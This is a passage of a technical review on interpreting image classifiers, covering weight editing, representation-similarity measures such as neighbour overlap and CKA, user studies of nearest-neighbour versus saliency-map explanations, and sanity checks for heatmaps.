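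Yang and colleagues also argue that edits like the snow one are riskier than their own, because the new key may lie outside the space covered by the keys in $C$, in which case the edit can disturb what the layer has already learned. This objection seems weak for snow, because Santurkar and colleagues computed $C$ from the whole test set, which includes snowy pictures, and $C$ has an inverse only if its keys cover the whole space.

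Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, had language models inspect a classifier's weights and rewrite some of them without any training. They scored each edit on images the language model had not seen, subtracting the share of unwanted changes from the share of successful ones. The task most like the snow edit was to correct misclassified sketches of one category. On ordinary networks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.72 and 0.82 on this task, where 1 is perfect. Across all tasks, however, editing lowered accuracy on the full test sets by three to four points, which shows that an edit can succeed at its task and still make the classifier worse overall. These edits almost always changed the final layer and used a different procedure from Santurkar's, so Santurkar's edits might not lower accuracy by the same amount.

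The damage can be much smaller when the edit only has to undo a known kind of fault. Li, Cai and colleagues (*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, 2026) planted faults in vision networks, such as flipped filters or colour channels in the wrong order, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find and repair them. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 intact ones alone, and no edit lowered a network's score by more than 0.03 points. Li and colleagues could compare each repaired network with the version that had no fault, but VGG16 never had a version that handled snow correctly, so Santurkar and colleagues had to decide which pictures the edited network should classify differently and which it should classify as before.

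## Comparing networks that were trained differently

The edited VGG16 differed from the original in a single layer. Two networks trained separately may have no weights in common, but a user can still highlight the same image region for both and compare the search results. Ulrich and Fong did this with two pairs of networks. In both cases they formed an impression from the search results and then tested it on a larger set of queries. The first test went against their impression, and the second only partly supported it.

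### Birds and dogs without labels

The first comparison set a network trained on labelled photographs beside one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, which means that it needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to tell which copies belong together. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, give the penalty for copy $i$, whose partner is copy $j$:

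$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)} .$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that the network produces for copy $i$, sim is cosine similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest wrong copies count. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The penalty is small if copy $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to the copies of other photographs. The penalty pushes the vectors of two different photographs apart even if both show the same breed of dog, whereas training on labels tends to pull those vectors together.

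In the searches for a bird and a dog, the supervised network's results mixed species and breeds at conv4 but not at conv5. SimCLR's results still mixed them at conv5, so its last stage seemed to Ulrich and Fong to resemble the supervised network's fourth stage.

To check, they searched with 100 whole photographs and counted how many of SimCLR's five nearest neighbours were also among the five from each supervised stage. SimCLR shared an average of 0.88 neighbours per photograph with the supervised conv5 and 0.54 with conv4. By this count, SimCLR's last stage is closer to the supervised network's last stage than to conv4, the opposite of what the pictures suggested.

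The count doesn't fully settle the matter, though. It used whole images, and highlighted regions could behave differently. It also measured overlap, whereas the impression was that SimCLR's results mixed breeds, as conv4's did. Two networks can both mix breeds and still return entirely different photographs, so the overlap could be zero even if the impression was right.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses a more direct measure of this, comparing a layer's neighbours with the labels as well as with the neighbours from another layer. The score against the labels is essentially the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own category. If this share were similar for SimCLR's conv5 and the supervised conv4, and much higher for the supervised conv5, the impression about variety would be supported even though the overlap suggests the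 opposite.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Fewer than one shared image in five sounds like very little. Researchers usually express such counts as a fraction called neighbour overlap. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in network $A$, and $N_k^B(i)$ those in network $B$. For $m$ queries,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big| .$$

The two results above are 0.18 and 0.11 on this scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$ when compared on $k$ neighbours in a collection of $n$ images. With five neighbours and 50,000 images, that is 0.0001, so both results are far above chance.

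For a stricter comparison, suppose both networks always returned five photographs from the query's category but picked them at random. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per category, so the two lists would share 5 × 5 / 50 = 0.5 images on average. The low numbers in the SimCLR test are therefore compatible with a lot of agreement about what the pictures show.

Overlap also depends on the size of the collection, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision network, DINOv2, with a language model that processed the captions of the same pictures. The two shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8 percent in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because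 there is only one other car. When there are thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision network can be one photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it can be one whose caption names the same model of car.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain why overlap falls as the collection grows. If a boundary around each query encloses its $k$ nearest neighbours in one network, the expected number of neighbours that differ in the second network is roughly the number of images that the second network moves out across this boundary. As the collection grows, the boundary shrinks, so smaller differences in distance can move an image across it. Both groups found that overlap stays roughly stable if $k$ grows in proportion to the collection.

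Five neighbours out of 50,000 images is one in 10,000, a much smaller share than ten out of 1,024, so a low overlap was likely from the start. But overlap can be well above zero even in a large collection. Koepke and colleagues report values between 0.35 and 0.62 in their two larger collections for pairs of networks that handle the same kind of data, such as two vision networks. They compared different pairs from Ulrich and Fong and picked the best-matching layers, so SimCLR's 0.18 is only weak evidence of an unusually large difference. Repeating the count with 5, 50 and 500 neighbours would show roughly how many are needed before the SimCLR and supervised networks start to agree.

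Two networks can have a perfect overlap even if they arrange groups of images very differently. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) gives an example with three tight clusters of images, in which the third cluster moves from beside the first to beside the second. Every image keeps its nearest neighbours because each cluster stays intact, so the overlap stays at 1. Similarly, one network could place snowploughs next to cars and another could place them next to ski slopes. The overlap would not reveal this difference if each snowplough's nearest neighbours were the same snowploughs in both networks.

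### Comparing all pairs of images

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses all pairs of images, not only the nearest ones. Like neighbour overlap, it never compares a vector from one network directly with a vector from the other. Such a comparison would be meaningless because the seventh channel of one network doesn't correspond to the seventh channel of another.

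The program runs the same $n$ images through both networks. For each network it makes a table with the dot product of every pair of image vectors, much like the tables of similarities in Gram anchoring. It then centres each table, which has the same effect as subtracting the average image vector before taking the dot products. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the two centred tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}} .$$

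This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

Suppose each network has one channel, and the images show an eagle, a dog and a car. The first network gives them the values 1, 0 and −1, so the dog is halfway between the other two. The second gives them 2, −1 and −1, so the dog is in the same place as the car. Both sets of values already average zero. The products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 9, and the tables have lengths 2 and 6, so the CKA is 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

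Grigg and colleagues used CKA to compare ResNet-50 networks trained with SimCLR and with supervision on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. At the ends of the blocks, the two kinds of network were similar through the early and middle stages but diverged quickly in the last stage, where the supervised features moved sharply towards the labels and SimCLR's became less sensitive to cropping and recolouring. The results also give some support to Ulrich and Fong's first impression, because when SimCLR's network entered a new stage, its features at first stayed most similar to those of an earlier supervised layer and caught up only some layers later.

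Inside the blocks, however, Grigg and colleagues found little similarity beyond the first few layers. The networks had built up similar features through different steps. VFS also reads ResNet-50's features inside a block. If the overlap test did the same, that choice may explain some of the disagreement, and comparing the block's output instead might reveal more shared neighbours.

### Why CKA can mislead

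CKA can be high for unrelated features when there are many channels and few images. Gröger and colleagues show that this false similarity grows with the ratio of channels $d$ to images $n$. If all channels vary equally and independently, it is about $d/(n+d)$. For the 2,048 pooled channels of ResNet-50, that is 0.95 with 100 images and 0.04 with 50,000. Real channels are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a CKA computed on only the 100 query photographs would still be hard to trust.

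Their remedy is to shuffle the images of one network, so that its eagle is paired with the other network's car, and compute the score again. Many shuffles give a range of scores for mismatched pictures. A high value from this range, $c$, becomes the new zero, and a raw score $s$ above it becomes $(s-c)/(1-c)$. If $c$ is 0.95, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.4. When researchers report the best score among all pairs of layers, they have to repeat the search for every shuffle, because the best of many random scores is also high.

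Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that as networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. After the correction, neighbour overlap still showed agreement between image and text networks, but CKA's rise with model size largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues dispute the CKA result. They found that the correction itself could remove the trend when researchers report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. When they fixed the layers in advance, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model.

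CKA can also come out too low. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned networks if researchers sample few images and few channels. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and they propose a related distance that has one.

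A bigger concern for users of VFS is that CKA mostly reflects coarse differences between images. In tests by Koepke and colleagues, the three strongest directions of variation accounted for 80 percent of its weight. The CKA between a vision network and a language model was 83 to 92 percent of the CKA between two vision networks, but on a measure that ranks all the distances between images, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA because both separate animals from vehicles, even if they group birds quite differently.

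Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, object that CKA counts features that serve no purpose. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector would lower the CKA, although the network could ignore them. They joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through one simple layer, and trained only that layer. If the combined network makes nearly as few errors as the original, the upper layers can use the other network's features. Between supervised and self-supervised networks, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9, but joining them raised the error by at most about 5 percentage points.

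A supervised network can probably use most of what a SimCLR network encodes, even if the two share few neighbours. But the layer that joins the two networks can rotate and stretch the vectors, which changes which images are close together, and it can discard information that isn't needed to predict the labels. If SimCLR's features recorded a dog's pose in more detail than the supervised ones, the combined network might classify just as well, so its accuracy wouldn't show the difference.

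Published results for CKA also conflict. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) found that several self-supervised methods produced very similar features, whereas Gwilliam and Shrivastava had reported low CKA between such methods. Similarities measured on one set of pictures also do not always carry over to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that this depends mainly on what the networks were trained to do, and less on their design or size. Switching to another measure may not help much, since *From Layers to Networks* (2026) cites a benchmark, ReSi, in which no measure performed well on every test.

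### Faces in a network that never saw people

In the other comparison, Ulrich and Fong used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on PASS, a collection of unlabelled photographs without human faces or body parts. Its creators meant it to replace ImageNet for self-supervised training, because many people in ImageNet's photographs never agreed to appear there. Both networks were trained with MoCo-v2, a method that, like SimCLR, matches altered copies of the same photograph.

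When Ulrich and Fong highlighted a face, they were surprised that the network trained on PASS found other faces. The network may have learned features from other subjects that also fit faces, such as rounded shapes with dark spots, or animal faces if PASS contains enough of them. The neighbours from the ImageNet network generally had higher scores, but scores from two networks aren't comparable.

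They therefore measured how well the matches fitted the faces. They searched with 508 faces and compared the matched regions with boxes that marked the faces in the photographs. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(R,F) = \frac{|R\cap F|}{|R\cup F|} .$$

Here $R$ is the matched region and $F$ is the face box. IoU is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Ulrich and Fong sorted the faces into four groups by size, and the network trained on ImageNet had the higher IoU in all four. In the individual searches, the PASS network had seemed less accurate mainly on small faces, so the measurement showed a more general weakness.

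The values themselves need care because the coarse grid limits them. A conv5 cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and a face of 20 by 20 pixels has 400. If the face lies entirely inside one cell, the best possible IoU is 400/1,024, or about 0.39, even when the search finds exactly the right cell. The limit also depends on where the face lies on the grid:

| Face | Best rectangle of whole cells | Highest possible IoU |
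|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels, inside one cell | 1 cell | 0.39 |
| 20 × 20 pixels, centred where four cells meet | 4 cells | 0.10 |
| 96 × 96 pixels, aligned with the grid | 9 cells | 1.00 |
| 96 × 96 pixels, half a cell off in both directions | 16 cells | 0.56 |

Another limitation is that VFS never resizes the mask. If the query face fills one cell and the match lies in the middle of a face 96 pixels wide, the IoU is only 1,024/9,216, or 0.11, even though every highlighted pixel belongs to a face. A low average IoU therefore doesn't mean a network matches faces to other things. The comparison between the two networks is more reliable, since both had the same grid and the same queries, and sorting the faces by size keeps small faces from being compared with large ones.

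IoU is also zero both when a match misses the face in a photograph and when the photograph contains no face. Some of the PASS network's matches were of the first kind, and Ulrich and Fong still count them as successful searches because the network found pictures with faces. The cells might have matched traces of the nearby face, or clothing or an indoor background that often appears with people. Reporting separately how many of the photographs contain a face and how many of the highlighted regions touch one would be more informative.

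Both numbers should be compared with a baseline, because a search of ImageNet can return photographs of people by chance, and photographers tend to put faces in similar places. A researcher could move the mask to the same position in randomly chosen photographs with faces, much as Qiu moved the boxes on chest X-rays, or run the searches with an untrained ResNet-50. If the PASS network scored no better than these baselines, the faces in its results would be less surprising.

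The gap between the networks also doesn't show how much worse the lack of people in PASS made its network. The queries came from ImageNet, so they were the kind of photographs the ImageNet network had learned from, but the PASS network had learned from a different source. A third network, trained on ImageNet without the pictures that contain people, would help separate the two effects. The result still matters for privacy, because leaving people out of the training photographs protects those who would have been in them but doesn't prevent anyone from using the finished network to look for faces.

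The SimCLR test shows why Ulrich and Fong call VFS a qualitative tool and want quantitative analysis to confirm its findings. A row of five pictures can easily suggest the wrong pattern. The follow-up measurement should use new queries, because the ones that prompted the idea will tend to support it. The user should also decide beforehand what to count. In the SimCLR test, counting shared photographs and counting breeds could have led to opposite conclusions, so someone who tried both could have reported whichever fitted their idea.

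## Similar images against saliency maps in experiments with people

Ulrich and Fong could test their impressions from a few similar images by running more searches and counting. People who see only the images must rely on their own judgement, and researchers have tested that judgement in several experiments. None of these experiments used VFS. Some compared similar images with saliency maps, and others let people see or choose the parts of an image that a program matched. Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen of Auburn University worked on most of them, so the results come largely from one group.

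### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. The network was ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Participants saw a picture, the network's label and its confidence in that label, and answered yes or no. Most also saw one of four explanations, and nobody saw more than one kind:

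- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of the picture that gives the predicted category the highest score;
- a heatmap from PoolNet, a program that marks the most conspicuous object and takes no account of ResNet-34;
- the three training photographs of the predicted category whose last-stage features were closest to those of the picture.

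Before each question, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three random training photographs of that category, so even those who saw only the confidence had some idea of what, for example, a lorikeet looks like. Each participant answered 40 questions. Ten of these were easy attention checks, and Nguyen and colleagues dropped anyone who got too many of them wrong.

One test used ImageNet pictures of all kinds, and the other used pictures of 120 dog breeds. Each included 150 photographs that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled incorrectly, and 150 adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make a network label them wrongly. No colour value changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered photographs looked almost the same to people.

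Nguyen and colleagues also made sure that the network's confidence was sometimes misleading. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard natural photographs. A photograph was hard if the network was right with a confidence below 0.3 or wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table gives the average accuracy on natural and adversarial images together.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
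|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| PoolNet heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM or PoolNet, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage over confidence alone. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. All these scores look less impressive given that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67 percent, and every group in the dog test did worse than that.

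Neighbours can help people spot a wrong label. When the network labelled an adversarial image of a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters don't have, so people could see that the label was wrong. A heatmap would often just mark the bird, whether the label was right or wrong. With dogs, however, the neighbours often showed a breed so similar to the real one that lay people couldn't tell them apart, which made the wrong label more convincing.

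PoolNet's heatmap was a useful control. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, which suggests that they learned little from Grad-CAM about ResNet-34 in particular. The test had no such control for the neighbours. Photographs picked by a different network might have helped just as much, because people can learn what a lorikeet looks like from any good picture of one. The neighbours' advantage therefore doesn't prove that people understood the network better.

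### When the network is usually right

A network in normal use makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-34 did in this test. To estimate how people would do with an ordinary mix of photographs, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the results by how common each kind of natural photograph is. The network is right with high confidence on about 71 percent of the dog photographs, for example.

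With these weights, heatmaps helped on ImageNet. A program that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would make the right decision 80.79 percent of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.79 percent, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77 percent. Neighbours also improved on confidence alone by about four points. People shown any of the three kinds of heatmap, including PoolNet's, beat the program by six to eight points, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

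On dog breeds, the program made the right decision 81.14 percent of the time. People with heatmaps or confidence alone did worse, while people with neighbours did best, at 82.88 percent. This seems to contradict the first table, where neighbours were among the worst for dogs. Separating right and wrong labels explains why, and the next table does this for the natural photographs, without the weights.

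| Percentage judged correctly | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85.62 | 60.80 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 59.38 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67 | 60.31 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| PoolNet heatmap | 83.77 | 60.42 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.28 | 63.33 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

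On dog images, seeing the neighbours mainly made people more willing to accept the network's label. People who saw them accepted 73 percent of the labels on natural dog photographs, compared with 67 percent for people who saw only the network's confidence. Accepting labels more often improves people's scores if the network is usually right and lowers them if it is often wrong.

The columns for wrong labels matter more to people who use VFS to investigate mistakes. Showing people neighbours raised the share of errors they recognised by 2.5 percentage points on ImageNet, but lowered it by almost nine points on dogs. Grad-CAM made people slightly worse at recognising errors in both tests.

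The 11 experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, and they took only the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.67 percent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because even if all 330 answers were independent, the difference would be only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also chose people familiar with nearest neighbours for the first group and people familiar with heatmaps for the second, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

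Researchers usually grade heatmaps without involving people, by checking how well they match a box drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that these grades hardly predicted whether people made the right decision. The highest correlation was 0.22 out of a possible 1, and for most combinations of heatmap and dataset the correlation was close to zero.

Unlike VFS results, the neighbours in this experiment were whole photographs, so people couldn't tell which part of the picture had produced the match. The neighbours also came only from the predicted category. If ResNet-34 had labelled the car on snow "snowplow", participants would have seen three snowplows. VFS could have returned ski slopes, frozen lakes or roads, which would have been more useful for understanding why the network made the mistake.

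### Neighbours from several categories

Later work removed the restriction to one category. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed people five neighbours of each bird photograph. One group of 33 lay people saw five birds of the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one bird from each of the five species the network ranked most likely. Each person judged 30 photographs from a set of 600, half of which the network had labelled incorrectly.

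Average accuracy rose from 54.55 to 64.58 percent when the photographs showed five species. In one example, the network labelled a tern "Caspian tern". Five photographs of Caspian terns made the label look right, because people didn't know that other terns look almost the same. When the photographs showed several kinds of tern, people could compare them.

| | Five birds of one species | One bird from each of five species |
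|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99 | 79.78 |

With five species instead of one, people found more than twice as many errors, but they also rejected more correct labels. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the network is wrong. The network in this study labeled 88.59 percent of all the test photographs correctly. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that people would make the right decision about 83 percent of the time with one species and about 76 percent with five. Someone who wants correct labels would do better with one species than with five, and better still by accepting every label, although five would remain the better choice for finding mistakes to investigate.

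This is encouraging for region search, because VFS doesn't restrict its results to the predicted category. But it doesn't deliberately include the likely alternatives either. If the five closest regions all belong to Caspian terns, the user sees only Caspian terns, as in the group that did worse. A user could avoid this by limiting the number of results per category, as Ulrich and Fong limited the results per camera in their iWildCam searches.

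Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct the network's labels using cosine similarity. They took the nearest photograph from each likely species and chose the species whose photograph had the highest similarity. This gave the right species only 60.20 percent of the time, compared with 85.83 percent for the network's own labels. When they took a vote among the 20 nearest photographs instead, accuracy was 85.46 percent. The features held enough information to identify most of the birds, but a single close match was an unreliable guide to the species. VFS users should therefore look at more than the first few results, especially when the categories are hard to tell apart.

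### Marking the parts that match

A program that compares whole images can match two photographs because their backgrounds are similar, even if their subjects differ. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of an ibex, a wild goat, standing against a blue sky. Such a program labelled it "parachute" because the closest matches showed parachutes in cloudy blue skies.

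They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare parts of images instead. Both use the 7 by 7 grid of cells from the last stage of ResNet-50. Each first finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the whole picture, then reranks these by the five best-matching pairs of patches. The label is the most common category among the top 20. The classifiers differ in how they decide which patches correspond. CHM-Corr matched the ibex mainly using patches that showed the animal, and labelled it correctly.

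The explanation showed people up to five neighbours of the image, with boxes around the five matching patches in each. The experiment compared this with the same neighbours without boxes, with neighbours found by comparing whole images, and with ResNet-50's label and confidence alone. 709 lay people took part, about 60 for each method and dataset. Half of the labels they saw were wrong.

| Average accuracy | ImageNet | Birds |
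|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Neighbours of the whole image | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr, without boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr, without boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, and both methods with boxes were significantly better than all the others. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best. This differs from the 2021 result, where neighbours gave the highest average on ImageNet. But each classifier came with its own set of photographs and mistakes, so the people who saw no explanation may have had errors that were easier to spot. Comparing the same classifier with and without boxes avoids most of this problem.

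The boxes mainly helped people notice mistakes. On birds, people who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.45 percent of the wrong labels. People with no explanation rejected 41.22 percent, and people who saw neighbours of the whole image rejected 33.22 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became more doubtful when a box marked a piece of background. People who saw the boxes also rejected more correct labels, as in the experiment with several species.

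This is the best evidence from these experiments that showing matching parts can help people, and VFS also shows matching parts. But in CHM-Corr the matches determine the label, so if a box marks a branch, the program used that branch to choose a species. ResNet-50 assigns its labels without comparing pictures, so it may have given little weight to a branch that VFS matches.

The people in this study also couldn't choose which patches to compare. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether human knowledge of birds would improve the choice by giving CHM-Corr patches over five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy was 83.27 percent with the patches the program selected itself, some of which may have shown background. It fell to about 81.5 percent with the five body parts and 82.27 percent with 15. The parts that seem most important to a person aren't necessarily the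 ones a network's features describe best, and a VFS user who highlights only a beak may miss this.

### Letting people choose the parts

Two years later, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always …* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) let people choose the patches themselves. This is the closest of these experiments to region search. Participants clicked cells in a 7 by 7 grid over a photograph of a bird, and CHM-Corr then compared only those patches and gave a new label with new matching photographs. In one case, CHM-Corr labelled a cardinal "summer tanager" from patches of its body, then changed the label to "cardinal" after a user added the beak.

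The participants were 18 people who knew machine learning well, mostly graduate students. They made 1,400 decisions about whether the program's first label was right. Their decisions were correct 72.68 percent of the time with fixed explanations and 73.57 percent when they could choose the patches, which is not a significant difference. They rejected about 60 percent of the wrong labels in both cases.

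The average hides larger differences, which depend on what happened after people chose new patches:

| First label | Label after choosing patches | Correct decisions about the first label |
|---|---|---|
| right | unchanged | 90.80 |
| right | changed to a wrong one | 75.21 |
| wrong | unchanged | 52.55 |
| wrong | changed to another wrong one | 62.11 |
| wrong | corrected | 65.43 |

When a wrong label stayed the same, people rejected it only 52.55 percent of the time, less often than people who couldn't choose patches. Some of these errors may have been harder to recognise, but Nguyen and colleagues think people became more confident in the label because it didn't change. VFS carries a similar risk, because a user who highlights a slightly different part of the snow and gets more ski slopes may take this as confirmation, even though both searches use nearly the same features.

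Choosing patches might help more elsewhere. The birds in this study were large and centred, so the program's own choice of patches was usually good enough. CHM-Corr also often failed to find the right species, whichever patches people selected. The study measured whether people recognised wrong labels, which is only part of what VFS is for. People may have learned a lot about which patches changed the label without getting better at identifying birds.

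Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, asked people what they thought of interactive explanations. Ruth Fong, who developed VFS with Ulrich, worked on the study. The 24 participants had different levels of knowledge about birds and machine learning, and each tried 12 explanations of a bird classifier. The explanations were mock-ups, made by hand so the researchers could control what people saw. They included heatmaps, bar charts of body parts, and matching image patches, each in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that hid less important parts, and the second showed labels when the user pointed at something. The third let the user edit the bird, for instance by changing a wing's colour, and see how the explanation and the predicted species changed.

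People preferred the labels to both the fixed version and editing. Half of them found editing overwhelming, because the six menus allowed 64 versions of each bird and one change could affect several parts of the explanation. Most dealt with this by changing one thing at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Twenty of the 24 still found editing useful for getting a general idea of how the classifier worked. But how well people rated their understanding of the classifier didn't differ significantly between the versions, and the study didn't measure whether they had understood it correctly.

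In this respect, VFS is more like editing than like the slider or the labels, because every new highlight can replace the whole page of results. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one change at a time and limiting the number of possible results. A VFS user could follow the first recommendation by either moving or enlarging the highlight, but not both at once. Panigrahi and colleagues also worry, as Cai and colleagues did about SMILY, that people may keep exploring until the explanation fits what they already believe.

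### What a heatmap can do that similar images can't

These experiments measured how well people judged labels, which favours similar images. Seeing other lorikeets helps a person decide whether a bird is a lorikeet much more than a heatmap does, since a heatmap is meant to show which pixels the network used.

Each heatmap is for one output of the network. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM can produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat", and each should mark the matching animal. A VFS search for the dog's head returns the same results for both labels because the search doesn't use the class scores.

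A heatmap also marks positions in the picture, so researchers can check it by changing the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test that starts with a blurred copy and restores the pixels in order of their importance on the heatmap. If the heatmap is accurate, the class score should rise quickly. When the explanation is a set of similar images, such as ski slopes, a reader can't predict from them how the score for "snowplow" would change if someone covered the snow.

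None of these experiments had people explain a mistake like labeling the car on snow a "snowplow", so they don't show which kind of explanation is more useful for that.

### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some heatmaps hardly depend on the network, although the argument for heatmaps assumes that they do. Several kinds looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. The paper proposed two tests.

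In the first test, a program replaces the network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap. It either randomises the layers cumulatively, from the last to the first, or randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so the heatmaps should change. If they don't, they can't show what the trained network learned.

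In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their maps, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes gradients similarly but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which produces much cleaner pictures. Those pictures barely changed however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, also failed.

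Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of the object remains visible even in a random network. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1 = 1$ is a bright pixel on the object and $x_2 = 0$ is a black pixel in the background. The gradient is (3, 2), and it changes if the weights change. Multiplied by the pixel values, it becomes (3, 0), and the background pixel gets zero whatever its weight. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in such maps after randomising several blocks of layers. The positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map, but someone looking at the picture might not notice.

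In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that these failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. Many of the images show a single object, such as a handwritten digit on a black background. A random network might respond most strongly to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should mark the digit too. Similar heatmaps for the two networks would then be reasonable.

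They therefore designed tasks in which the heatmaps from a trained network and a random one should mark different things. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the espresso's group of categories. The random network's heatmaps marked both halves, while the trained network's marked only the espresso. This was true of both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so both methods passed on these tasks.

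This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network in some cases, although Yona and Greenfeld mostly show example pictures and compare only two methods. But with an ordinary photograph of a single bird, a user still can't tell from guided backpropagation whether the network learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a heatmap that is independent of the network. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both good and bad ones can pass it.

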